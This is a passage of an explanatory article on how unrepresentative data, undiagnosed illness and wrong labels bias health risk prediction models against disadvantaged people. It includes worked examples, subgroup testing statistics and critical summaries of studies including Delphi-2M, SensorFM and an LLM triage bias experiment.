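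The AUC would not reveal a problem of this kind because it depends only on how a model ranks people, and lowering everyone's predicted risk by a tenth leaves the ranking unchanged. A model can therefore have a good AUC and still give an authority the wrong number of cases to plan for.

Li and colleagues also argue that relative risks may still hold in a study as large as UK Biobank. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by the same factor in volunteers and in everyone else, correcting the model's average risk is enough. That is plausible for smoking but not safe to assume for every input, since some associations in UK Biobank had the opposite sign from those in the census.

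### When disadvantage is an input

If the records show who is disadvantaged, and the 100 disadvantaged people in them are typical of their group, under-sampling does not by itself bias the model's predictions. The model would predict 20% for one group and 10% for the other, which would average to the correct 14% in the population.

The share of people who are disadvantaged does affect the AUC. The same two predictions give an AUC of 0.55 in the records and 0.60 in the population, because knowing who is disadvantaged better separates people with the outcome from those without it when more people are disadvantaged. A difference in AUC between two datasets therefore does not necessarily mean the model works better in one of them.

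The remaining problem is that the model estimates risk less precisely for disadvantaged people. The standard error of the estimated risk is 4 percentage points for the 100 disadvantaged people and 1 percentage point for the other 900.

Adding inputs makes this worse. Only about 20 of the 100 disadvantaged people fall ill, which leaves very little data for estimating how age, smoking and blood pressure affect risk in that group. If 30 of them smoke and 9 of those smokers fall ill, the standard error of the smokers' risk is more than 8 percentage points.

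Modellers have two common ways to cope with so little data, and both can work against the smaller group. One is to assume that each input has the same effect in everyone. If it does not, the model will mostly fit the larger group. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that algorithms typically minimise the sum of the errors over all the training records, so here the advantaged group counts nine times as much. They also describe Face2Gene, software that recognises Down syndrome from photographs, which was 80% accurate in white patients and 37% accurate in African patients. That gap relates to ancestry, not income, but a shortage of examples could affect poor people in the same way wherever the signs of an illness differ between groups.

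The other way is *shrinkage*, which moves estimates for small groups towards the overall average. Suppose a method moves the disadvantaged group's estimate halfway to the overall average of 11%. Its standard error falls from 4 points to 2, but the expected prediction is now 15.5%, which is 4.5 points too low. Shrinkage often improves a model's overall accuracy, so anyone who checks only that figure will miss the bias in the smaller group's predictions.

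### When missing diagnoses look like good health

A person who does not have diabetes and a person who has never been tested for it usually look the same in a health record, because neither has a diagnosis. Most models treat both as healthy. Since records tend to capture less of poorer people's care, these models can underestimate poorer people's risk.

Suppose a long-term condition explains all the difference in risk between the authority's two groups. People with the condition have a 30% risk of the illness and people without it have a 5% risk, whatever their circumstances. The condition affects 60% of disadvantaged people and 20% of advantaged people, so the groups have their usual risks of 20% and 10%. Suppose the authority now has a representative sample of 400 disadvantaged and 600 advantaged people. Every advantaged person with the condition has a diagnosis, but only half of the disadvantaged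 people with it do. The model's only input is the diagnosis.

| | People | Number who fall ill | Actual risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the record, either group | 240 | 72 | 30% | 30% |
| No diagnosis, disadvantaged | 280 | 44 | 16% | 9% |
| No diagnosis, advantaged | 480 | 24 | 5% | 9% |

The predictions average 14% over the whole sample, so the model is calibrated overall. But they average 15% for disadvantaged people, whose risk is 20%, and 13% for advantaged people, whose risk is 10%. The largest error is for the 120 disadvantaged people who have the condition without a diagnosis. Their risk is 30%, but the model predicts 9%. Adding disadvantage as an input would correct the averages, but the model still could not distinguish those 120 people from the 160 disadvantaged people who do not have the condition.

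Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, looked for this problem in 134,513 All of Us participants. In the previous year, 43% had had trouble affording care and 35% had delayed it. More than half reported at least one of these problems, so a shortage of such people in the data is an unlikely explanation for any errors. (Poor access is not quite the same as disadvantage, since some people put off care because they were nervous.)

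The researchers compared the conditions that participants reported with the conditions in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often for people with poor access to care. High blood pressure was missing from the records of many people in both groups who reported having it, 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others.

Zink and colleagues then trained a model on the records of 52,046 people to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within two years. They measured its *sensitivity*, the share of people later diagnosed whom the model had flagged as high-risk. Sensitivity was 66% for people with no access problems, 58% for those who had trouble affording care, and 57% for those who had delayed it. The AUC was also lower in the last two groups, but not significantly. This is roughly what one would expect if missing diagnoses lowered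 the predicted risks of people with poor access, leaving fewer of them above the cut-off. The gap also nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the model participants' self-reported conditions.

The result is less certain than the published confidence intervals imply. The intervals extend less than 1 percentage point either way, but only 0.6% of the sample, about 310 people, got a diagnosis. With so few cases, the margin of error on each group's sensitivity should be more than 5 percentage points. People with poor access were also younger, and a model that uses age will place fewer young people above a fixed cut-off even if their records are complete.

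#### Delphi-2M

Gaps in records can also affect a model in ways that are harder to anticipate. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's age, sex, past diagnoses, weight, smoking and drinking. The model adapts the design of a language model, with diagnoses in place of words, and was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants.

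They tested it on later diagnoses in UK Biobank, with a one-year gap between the prediction and the period they checked. The average AUC across diseases was 0.69. They then applied the model without retraining to registry data on 1.93 million people in Denmark, where the average AUC was 0.67. The drop is small given that the Danish data came from national registries instead of volunteers and had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. Still, with an AUC of 0.67, the predicted rates could be too high or too low throughout Denmark, and the national average could hide a lower AUC for poorer Danes.

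UK Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from general practitioners, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but it does not have every source for every participant and period. If someone's hospital data are missing, all the diagnoses recorded only there are missing too. Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, where 93% of diagnoses came from hospitals, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

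Some of this difference is probably real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of it is an artefact of incomplete data. A participant whose hospital records never reached UK Biobank would get a low predicted rate of septicaemia, partly because the data would not show septicaemia even if that person had it. (The data have a similar gap for deaths. People had to be alive to enrol, so the training data contain no deaths before recruitment, and this distorts the model's estimates of mortality.)

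This is good evidence that a model can learn how its data were collected, but it does not measure harm to poor people, because the comparison was between people with and without hospital records. To find such harm, researchers would have to compare predicted and actual rates among deprived people with incomplete records. The error could go in either direction. Someone who rarely sees a general practitioner but ends up in hospital might get predictions that are too high.

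Deprivation was not an input to Delphi-2M, yet the model reproduced the higher rates of disease among more deprived participants. Past diagnoses, weight and smoking presumably provided much of the same information. Leaving out deprivation may therefore matter less for a model with detailed inputs than for the authority's simple one. However, Delphi-2M reproduced the rates among deprived volunteers, which may differ from those among deprived people in general.

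### When undiagnosed illness becomes a wrong label

Suppose the authority counts people as ill only if they have a diagnosis, and doctors diagnose 90% of the advantaged people who fall ill but only 50% of the disadvantaged people who do. The risk of illness is still 10% in the advantaged group and 20% in the disadvantaged group, but the records show 9% and 10%. A model trained on these labels would predict almost the same risk for both groups, regardless of how many records it had or what share came from each group.

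This error is harder to detect than one caused by missing inputs. In the example with the undiagnosed long-term condition, the authority could compare the predicted risk in disadvantaged people (15%) with the observed risk (20%). Here the model predicts 10% and 10% have a diagnosis, so the model would look perfectly calibrated.

To detect wrong labels, researchers need a test that everyone took, whether or not a doctor thought it necessary. UK Biobank took blood from participants when they enrolled. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the results from 186,449 of them to find people whose values were in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia, then checked whether each person's records contained a diagnosis or treatment.

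Next they trained models to select people with no record of the condition for testing. They trained some on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood results, using the same inputs for both. The last column of the table shows how many fewer people with abnormal values the diagnosis-trained models found when each model selected 10% of people for testing.

| Condition | People with abnormal values who had no record of the condition | Share of these who had one within five years | Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on diagnoses |
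|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

Finding each case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood results, 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, and 33 when people were tested at random.

The choice of label also affected who the models found. The diabetes model trained on diagnoses flagged 32% of the non-white participants who had abnormal blood values but no diabetes record, while the model trained on blood results flagged 89%. The second model reached 89% by flagging 74% of all non-white participants without a record, and only about 3% of those it flagged had abnormal values. Part of the difference may also come from the blood test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

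Later diagnoses are not always a good check on such models. Among people whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had values in the diabetes range when they enrolled. A model that predicts new diagnoses is therefore partly predicting when a doctor will notice an existing illness. Of the anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was worst at identifying people who were already anaemic.

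The study found that diagnoses of anaemia were better labels for poor people than for richer people. Among participants with low haemoglobin, 45% of those in the most deprived fifth had a record of anaemia at enrolment, compared with 34% in the least deprived fifth. Among those without a record, the most deprived were 11 percentage points more likely to get one within five years, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. Recognition of kidney disease did not differ significantly with deprivation. Recognition of diabetes was somewhat faster in more deprived participants after adjustment for other characteristics.

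Jeong and colleagues could not tell why. Deprived participants may have seen doctors more often because of other illnesses, and the National Health Service does not charge for those visits. The pattern might differ in a country where people delay care because of its cost. Doctors may also have had good reason not to record a borderline result, since a single abnormal blood test is not a diagnosis.

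Too much testing can distort labels, as can too little. The excess of prostate cancer in UK Biobank was greatest among the least deprived men, and Li and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men are more likely to have the blood test that detects it. If they are right, a model trained on these diagnoses would predict a higher risk of prostate cancer for more prosperous men, even though part of the difference comes from their cancers being more likely to be found.

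### Whether larger datasets help

SensorFM, the Google model trained on data from five million device users, is a good test of whether scale helps. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to 35 prediction tasks using questionnaires, diagnoses and blood tests from 13,985 people in three other studies.

Enlarging the model and the dataset together raised the average AUC for yes-or-no outcomes from 0.66 to 0.75, and Google Research reports no sign of the gains levelling off. Adding data alone helped less. For the largest model, going from 500,000 to five million users raised the average AUC only from 0.746 to 0.752.

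These are averages over people who own the devices. The paper's demographic table covers age, gender, height, weight and ethnicity, but not income or education, so readers cannot calculate a representation ratio for people with low incomes or little education. Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the users may not represent the wider population and that future studies need to validate the model in subgroups.

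The paper includes Medicaid enrollment only as something to predict. The smallest model identified people on Medicaid with an AUC of 0.70, and the largest with 0.81. Wearable data evidently contain information about poverty, perhaps through working hours, disability or sleep, and larger models extract more of it. Such a model may partly distinguish poorer users without having their incomes, which would make it less likely to predict the same average for everyone. Its predictions of diabetes or depression could still be inaccurate for people on Medicaid, and researchers would have to report results for that group separately to show whether they are accurate.

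The shortage of examples recurs when researchers adapt the model to a particular illness, because labels are much scarcer than sensor data. SensorFM had diabetes labels for 1,524 people, about 130 of whom had diabetes. These people came from a study that required participants to own a Fitbit and to have used it on at least 75% of days for three months. Of the 4,416 people who enrolled, only 1,655 supplied complete data. In one of the other studies, 12.3% of participants were on Medicaid. If the same share of the people with diabetes were on Medicaid here, the model had about 16 such cases to learn from.

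SensorFM handles gaps better than many models of health records. Its training method marks missing readings as missing instead of treating them as zeros, so a watch left on a bedside table need not look like a person lying still. Health records rarely allow this, because they seldom show whether anyone checked for an illness that isn't recorded.

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about who is missing from their data. They trained a model on 161,855 volunteers who used an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and they warn that this may have introduced selection bias related to socioeconomic status. They also kept only weeks in which people wore the watch on at least five days, and only people with at least five such weeks. If poorer people wear an Apple Watch less, as was the case with Fitbits in All of Us, these rules would exclude more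 of them.

A larger dataset may be a real improvement over 100 records, but it does not supply missing diagnoses or correct wrong labels.

### Errors that under-sampling does not cause

A model can also treat poor people differently because of what it is trained to predict, and a more representative sample would not fix this. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined in 2019. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less in need. Jeong and colleagues cite this work to show how training on a proxy can distort whom a model selects.

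The study concerned race, but cost is a poor measure of need for anyone who cannot afford care. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one receives £5,000 of treatment and the other receives £2,000 because he misses appointments to keep his job. A model that predicts cost will rank the first person higher. Both costs may be accurate, and both people may be in the data, but the model is predicting the wrong thing. This differs from the error caused by an undiagnosed illness, where the right thing is being measured but is recorded incorrectly.

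Language models are a different example, because their output can change with a patient's stated poverty. In Wong (2026), *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, three models assessed the same patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea, and only the patient's description of their circumstances changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23% of answers when the patient was from one of the nicer parts of the city and 73% when the patient was in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 63% of answers when the patient had private insurance and 100% when the patient was uninsured. GPT-5.4-mini's rate ranged only from 87% to 100%, which Wong treats as suggestive.

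The poorer patients got the safer advice, because these symptoms can indicate dangerous pressure in the skull and call for urgent assessment in anyone. The 23% is therefore the more worrying figure. Gemini rated the symptoms as equally severe in every case and changed only its advice. Wong suggests the models assume poor patients will struggle to get a follow-up appointment, though their output did not include this reason.

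The experiment collected 30 answers from each model for each description but used only one set of symptoms, so the pattern may not hold for other illnesses. It varied what the patient said, not who was in the training data, so it provides no evidence that under-sampling caused the difference.

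## Testing a model on disadvantaged groups

Suppose the health authority gathers another 1,000 records in the same way as the first and uses them to test a model that flags people at high risk of falling ill. The model had flagged 95 of the 110 people in the new records who fell ill, a sensitivity of 86%, but 90 of those 110 people were advantaged. The authority has to test the model separately on disadvantaged people to learn how well it works for them. It can then weight each group's results by the group's share of the population to work out how well the model would perform overall. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends checking subgroups, according to the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*.

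### Choosing the measure and the error

The authority should choose its measure of disadvantage and the errors it cares about before it sees any results. If it tries enough combinations, it is likely to find a gap by chance, and it may be tempted to report a combination that hides a real gap.

Different measures of disadvantage pick out different people, so a model could work well for the group identified by one measure and badly for the group identified by another. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, scored 3,041 older people in Minnesota on a housing index and an area index. Of the 652 people in the lowest quarter on the housing index, only 12% lived in areas that ranked in the most deprived quarter nationally, and 40% lived in the most deprived 30% of areas in the state. According to *KAISEN* (2026),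 audits rarely cover money, education, access to care, neighbourhood and social circumstances in the same study. Sometimes the data limit which measures can be used. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* used Korean insurance claims, which don't record income, so its test relied on whether people had Medical Aid, the public cover for people with low incomes.

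Which error matters most depends on what the authority will do with the model. If nurses will offer help to everyone it flags, the worst error is to miss someone who falls ill, so the authority should look first at sensitivity. If flagged people will have an unpleasant or expensive test, the authority should also look at the *false-positive rate*, the share of people flagged among those who stay well. If the authority will use the predicted risks to plan its budget, it needs good calibration.

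When two groups have different risks, a model generally can't perform equally well for both on every measure. Suppose 10% of advantaged people and 20% of disadvantaged people fall ill, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in each group. Of the advantaged people it flags, 31% will fall ill, compared with 50% of the disadvantaged people it flags. Someone who looked only at those last two figures might conclude that the model is worse for advantaged people.

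The AUC does not need a cut-off, but it depends on how varied a group is. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* tested a model of high blood pressure on Chile's national health survey. The model's AUC was 0.89 overall but between 0.74 and 0.76 within each of three age bands. Age predicts blood pressure well, but it helps little in ranking people of about the same age. A lower AUC among disadvantaged people could likewise mean only that they are more alike in age or health than the population as a whole.

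### The authority's results

The table gives the authority's results by group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Advantaged people | Disadvantaged people | All records | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81 of 90, 90% (82–95%) | 14 of 20, 70% (48–85%) | 86% | 79% |
| False-positive rate | 162 of 810, 20% (17–23%) | 12 of 80, 15% (9–24%) | 20% | 18% |
| Average predicted risk | 10.6% | 15% | 11% | 12.3% |
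| Share who fell ill | 10% (8–12%) | 20% (13–29%) | 11% | 14% |

The population column uses the same inverse probability weights as before, 4 for each disadvantaged person and 0.67 for each advantaged person. The weighted sensitivity is (81 × 0.67 + 14 × 4) / (90 × 0.67 + 20 × 4), or 79%. This is lower than the 86% in the records because disadvantaged people account for 18% of cases in the records but 57% in the population. Among 100,000 residents, 14,000 fall ill in a year. An authority that relied on the 86% figure would expect the model to miss about 1,900 of them, but the model would miss 3,000, of whom 2,400 are disadvantaged.

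The model also looks perfectly calibrated in the records overall, because it predicted 110 cases and there were 110. But it predicted 95 cases among advantaged people, who had 90, and 15 among disadvantaged people, who had 20. These errors cancel out in the records but not in the population, where the model predicts a risk of 12.3% and the true risk is 14%.

Because disadvantaged people are under-sampled, all the figures for them are uncertain, and the model is harder to test on them than on other groups. The sensitivity of 70% is based on only 20 people, so the model's true sensitivity for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. This uncertainty also affects the weighted figure, which has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, compared with 6 for the unweighted one.

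The sensitivity intervals in the table are *Wilson intervals*, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 50% to 90% for the disadvantaged group, but it is less reliable in small samples. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals from this method, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 91.4% of the time with 10 people in a subgroup and 95.6% of the time with 200.

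### How many people a test needs

To estimate the model's sensitivity for disadvantaged people to within 5 percentage points, the authority would need records of about 320 of them who fell ill. At a 20% risk of illness, that requires records of about 1,600 disadvantaged people. A representative sample of 4,000 records would include that many, but the authority would need 16,000 records if disadvantaged people were as under-represented as they are in its current data.

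The authority can also test whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would explain. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each subgroup with everyone else by dividing the difference in their rates by its standard error. The authority's gap is 20 points and its standard error is 8.5, so the p-value is about 0.02, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. To allow for multiple comparisons, the study applies a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. If the authority had tried three measures of disadvantage, the threshold would be 0.017 and the same gap would not be significant.

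A group can be so small that even the most extreme result is not statistically significant. Suppose a model selects half of all patients for extra care but nobody in a group of four. The chance that four typical patients would all be passed over is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a test at the 5% level could not detect even this complete exclusion. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes, so an auditor can tell in advance whether a test could find a problem.

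In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted the same gap in groups of different sizes. Their method detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and 95% with 120. They recommend treating a gap as unresolved when a small sample fails to confirm it. They also suggest looking at other evidence, such as the inputs a model uses and how people act on its output. The authority could check, for example, whether its model relies on diagnoses often missing from disadvantaged people's records.

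Some researchers set a minimum in advance. The Korean study did not interpret results for any group with fewer than 30 outcomes, a rule that would exclude the authority's 20. A dataset can be large enough to develop a model but too small to test it on every group. The first part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model of acute kidney injury, for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 white patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. Researchers who work out these group sizes while planning a study still have time to recruit more people.

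### Tests on real models

#### Childhood asthma

An early direct test by socioeconomic status came from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2022. Researchers there had built two models to predict which children with persistent asthma would have an attack within a year. They measured socioeconomic status with the HOUSES index, which combines a home's value, floor area, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They then compared how the models performed for children in the lowest quarter of the index and for the rest.

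The main measure was the *balanced error rate*, the average of the false-positive rate and the share of cases missed. Random guessing would give 50%. For the simpler model, the rate was 53% in the lowest quarter and 39% in the other children, a ratio of 1.35. For the other model, the ratio was 1.25. Missed attacks caused most of the difference. Among children who went on to have an attack, the simpler model identified 38% of those in the lowest quarter and 59% of the rest, while the other model identified 50% and 76%.

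Poorer children's records were also less complete. In the data used to train the models, asthma severity was missing for 41% of children in the lowest quarter and 24% of the others, and smoking status was missing for 73% and 38%. The researchers plausibly suggest that these gaps may explain the models' errors, but they did not test whether filling the gaps would improve the predictions. They also report more undiagnosed asthma among poorer children, at 12% against 9.8%. The 12% is 4 of 34 children, so the difference amounts to less than one child.

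The study was small, with 133 children in the training set and 113 in the test set, all from one clinic. Only 15 of the test children were in the lowest quarter, and 8 of these had an attack. The sensitivity of 38% therefore represents 3 of 8 children, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 69%. If the simpler model had identified one more of them, the ratio of error rates would have been 1.19 instead of 1.35, below the researchers' threshold of 1.25 for a meaningful difference. They rightly call their findings preliminary.

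An area deprivation index would have been even less useful. Only six children in the test set lived in the most deprived quarter of areas nationally, and none of them had an attack, so there was no way to calculate the model's sensitivity for this group.

#### Dementia

Liu, Garg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the asthma study, ran a larger test in the same county. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether someone would develop dementia within a year. The first of their two cohorts was the 3,041 people mentioned above, whom researchers had examined for dementia. The second was 19,572 people whose dementia status came from diagnosis codes in their medical records.

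With men and women combined, the balanced error rate was higher in the more deprived group in 19 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would give, because the same people were reused with different models and measures. The size of the gap also varied. In the smaller cohort, one model had an error rate of 46% for people in the lowest quarter on the housing index and 39% for everyone else. In the larger cohort, where only the area index was available, the gaps were between 1 and 3 percentage points, and in one comparison the more deprived group had the lower error rate.

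The paper describes nearly all of these differences as statistically significant, which is hard to believe. For instance, it reports a significant difference between error rates of 44% and 45% in men, although the interval for the second figure runs from 12% to 67%. The significance tests probably treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as 1,000 separate observations. With enough resamples, almost any difference would then appear significant.

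The confidence intervals are a better guide. Of the 60 pairs of intervals, counting the results for men, women and both together, only one pair does not overlap. This is a strict standard, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. In the pair that does not overlap, a model's error rate was 57% for men in the lowest quarter on the housing index, which is worse than random guessing, and 39% for other men. For women, the same model's error rate was similar in both groups. One clear result in 60 could easily be chance, but the consistent direction of the smaller gaps makes it more likely that some of them are real.

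#### Other models

Recent tests of other models have had mixed results. *Primary care prediction of hip and knee replacement 1–5 years in advance* found that the model performed worse for patients in more deprived areas of the UK, even though joint replacement was more common there. These patients also had fewer visits and records, so missing information may have been part of the cause.

The Chilean study found no significant difference in AUC by education (p-values from 0.11 to 0.57) or by type of health insurance (p = 0.48). An earlier analysis by the same researchers had suggested that the model's performance varied with education, but the pattern did not hold up once they accounted for uncertainty. Subgroup results reported without confidence intervals can therefore mislead, although a non-significant difference does not prove that the model performs equally well across groups.

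Results can also vary between outcomes within a single study. *Time-Dynamic AI Models to Predict Quality of Life* tested models for people with breast cancer. Among patients with less education, the AUC was 0.90 for predicting financial difficulties, the highest in any group the study examined, and 0.47 for predicting nausea and vomiting, the lowest. The interval for the nausea and vomiting AUC was 0.31 to 0.63, so the model may have been slightly useful or no use for predicting that outcome.

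Another test is whether disadvantage predicts the outcome among people to whom a model gives the same risk. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* applied this test to PREVENT, a set of American equations for the risk of heart disease and stroke, in 1,998 Black and white adults. At the same predicted risk, unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.4). Poverty, education and home ownership did not show a strong association. The ten-year risk of death was 2.75%, or about 55 deaths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of poverty.

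These studies give reason to expect that a model may be less accurate for poorer people, but they don't justify assuming the same loss of accuracy for every model. Someone who wants to use a particular model still has to test it on this group.

### When only part of the population is visible

Weighting a test result to the population works only if the weights include every characteristic that affected both who got into the data and how well the model performs. Researchers can often observe only a few of these characteristics in the population. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) show how to calculate how large a model's average error in the population could be when the others are unobserved.

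The method divides the characteristics that affect selection into two sets. For the first set, *k*, researchers have individual data on both the sample and the population. A census might supply age and income, for example. For the second set, *h*, they have individual data only on the sample. Let *x* be the model's inputs, *y* the outcome, and *loss* any measure of error that is never negative. Then:

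average loss in the population ≤ average over the sample of (w × φ × loss)

w = P(k) / P(k | in the sample)

φ = max over h of P(x, y | k, h, in the sample) / P(x, y | k, in the sample)

The first factor, w, is an ordinary weight, equal to one divided by the group's representation ratio. The second, φ, allows for characteristics that researchers can't observe in the population. Each group *k* in the population is an unknown mixture of people with different values of *h*. The frequency of a particular combination of inputs and outcome in that mixture is an average of its frequencies at each value of *h*. This average can't exceed the largest of those frequencies, so the method uses the largest as an upper bound.

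In a simple example, the model's flag is the only input, and each wrong flag counts as one error. Of the 100 disadvantaged people in the authority's records, 80 have a regular doctor and 20 don't. The authority knows how many people in the whole population lack a regular doctor, but not how many of them are disadvantaged.

| Disadvantaged people | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
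| With a regular doctor | 3 of 80 (3.75%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 16.25% |
| Without a regular doctor | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 25% |
| Worst case for the bound | 15% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Suppose the model makes errors for 19% of advantaged people, whether or not they have a regular doctor. The bound is then 0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 22.4%, while weighting by disadvantage alone gives an estimate of 18.6%. If half of the disadvantaged people in the population have no regular doctor, the true figure is 19.7%, which is above the weighted estimate and below the bound. The bound is higher than it needs to be because it takes the worst figure separately for each type of error, and no group in the table has an error rate of 27.5%.

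The method depends on two main assumptions, which resemble the exchangeability and positivity conditions for weighting an effect estimate. *Conditional independence* means that among people with the same values of *k* and *h*, being in the sample is unrelated to the inputs and the outcome. *Common support* means that every combination of characteristics, inputs and outcome found in the population could also appear in the sample.

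Researchers also have to work out which characteristics belong in *h*. Liu, Wang and Altman do this using population averages, which are easier to obtain than individual data. They fit a selection model that makes the weighted sample match those averages, and keep the characteristics that clearly contribute to it.

They tested the method on artificial data and on 255,612 All of Us participants. In both cases they simulated the selection, so they knew the true error in the full group. For All of Us, they made the chance of being sampled depend on characteristics such as income, insurance and housing. They measured error by *log loss*, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. (If a model gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the loss is 0.22; at 50%, it is 0.69.) The table shows how often the bound and the estimate from the best of four ordinary weighting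 methods were each at least as high as the true loss, allowing for a small tolerance.

| Data | Selection | Bound held | Best weighting method | Average excess over the true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Simple | 89% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Artificial | Complex | 90% | 50% | 0.06 |
| All of Us | Simple | 91% | 80% | 0.01 |
| All of Us | Complex | 97% | 82% | 0.06 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the weighting methods, which estimate the true value and so should fall below it fairly often. Still, an authority that wants to avoid overestimating a model would be better off with the bound. The bound is not guaranteed to hold in practice, and it failed in 3% to 11% of cases because the assumptions do not hold exactly in a finite sample.

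The method gives up precision. An excess of 0.06 is twice the smallest increase in loss in the tests, 0.03, so the bound can make a modest problem look serious. In the complex All of Us tests, the weights also reduced the effective sample size to about one twenty-sixth of the number of records. The method works best with a few categorical variables. With artificial data that followed a bell curve, it underestimated the loss about as much as the ordinary methods did.

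Liu, Wang and Altman then tested the method on real data. They trained models on MIMIC-IV, a dataset that many researchers use to develop medical models, which has records of more than 200,000 patients from a single American hospital. They used All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could compare the bound with the true increase in loss, and they report that it came close and did much better than the other methods. They show the size of the increase only in a chart, without figures, though they chose tasks in which it was at least 0.03. All of Us had no matching data for deaths within eight hours, so they could not check the method's prediction that the model would do worse outside the hospital.

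All of Us participants are volunteers, so a bound for All of Us may not hold for the United States, although the paper describes the program as nationally representative. The method also limits only the average error across the whole target population, so a model could stay within the bound and still do very badly for a small disadvantaged group. The researchers leave bounds for subgroups to future work.

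### What the same records cannot reveal

Researchers often split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training data. But anyone who never entered the dataset is missing from both parts.

Suppose a quarter of the disadvantaged people in the authority's population have no health record, so the model can't flag them. If they have the same risk of illness as other disadvantaged people, the model's sensitivity for the whole group is 0.75 × 70%, or about 53%. The test would still show 70%, however many records the authority collected. Neither weighting nor the bound would help, because common support fails when some people could never have entered the sample. Liu, Wang and Altman provide checks that can warn of such violations, but acknowledge that partial data can't prove the assumptions hold.

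Undiagnosed illness is a problem even when everyone has a record. In the earlier example, the model flagged 14 of the 20 disadvantaged people who fell ill. Suppose doctors diagnosed only 10 of the 20, and the model flagged 9 of those 10 and 5 of the 10 undiagnosed people.

| Disadvantaged people | True result | Result according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
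| False-positive rate | 12 of 80 (15%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

The model's results for advantaged people were 90% and 20%, so it now looks almost perfectly fair. The test counts five undiagnosed people as false alarms because the model flagged them, and five as correct predictions because the model missed them.

Many tests are open to this error. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*, for example, tested a model on patients of London practices at different levels of deprivation, but assumed that patients with no recorded cardiovascular event had not had one. Liu, Garg and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their dementia study and suggest that it probably inflates the number of false negatives among poorer people. Its direct effect is instead to hide false negatives and add false positives, because people with undiagnosed dementia are counted as healthy.

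Their smaller cohort avoids much of this problem, because researchers assessed the participants for dementia whether or not a doctor had diagnosed it. The models still tended to make more errors for poorer people in that cohort, so missing diagnoses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the participants had agreed to hours of cognitive testing and had at least some medical records from the previous five years, so the result may not hold for poorer people who would not agree to testing and have no recent records.

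## Repairing a model with the data already collected

If the health authority can't collect more records this year, it can still change how it trains its model on the 1,000 it has, or limit whom it uses the model for. Each repair fixes a particular kind of error, so the authority needs to know whether the errors come from the mix of people in the data, a missing input or missed diagnoses.

### Weighting the training records

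Software trains a model by adjusting it to make its total error over the training records, the *training loss*, as small as possible. Each record normally counts once, but the authority can multiply each record's error by the weight it used to correct the effect estimate, which is 4 for a disadvantaged person and 0.67 for anyone else. The advantaged group then counts 1.5 times as much as the disadvantaged group, down from nine times.

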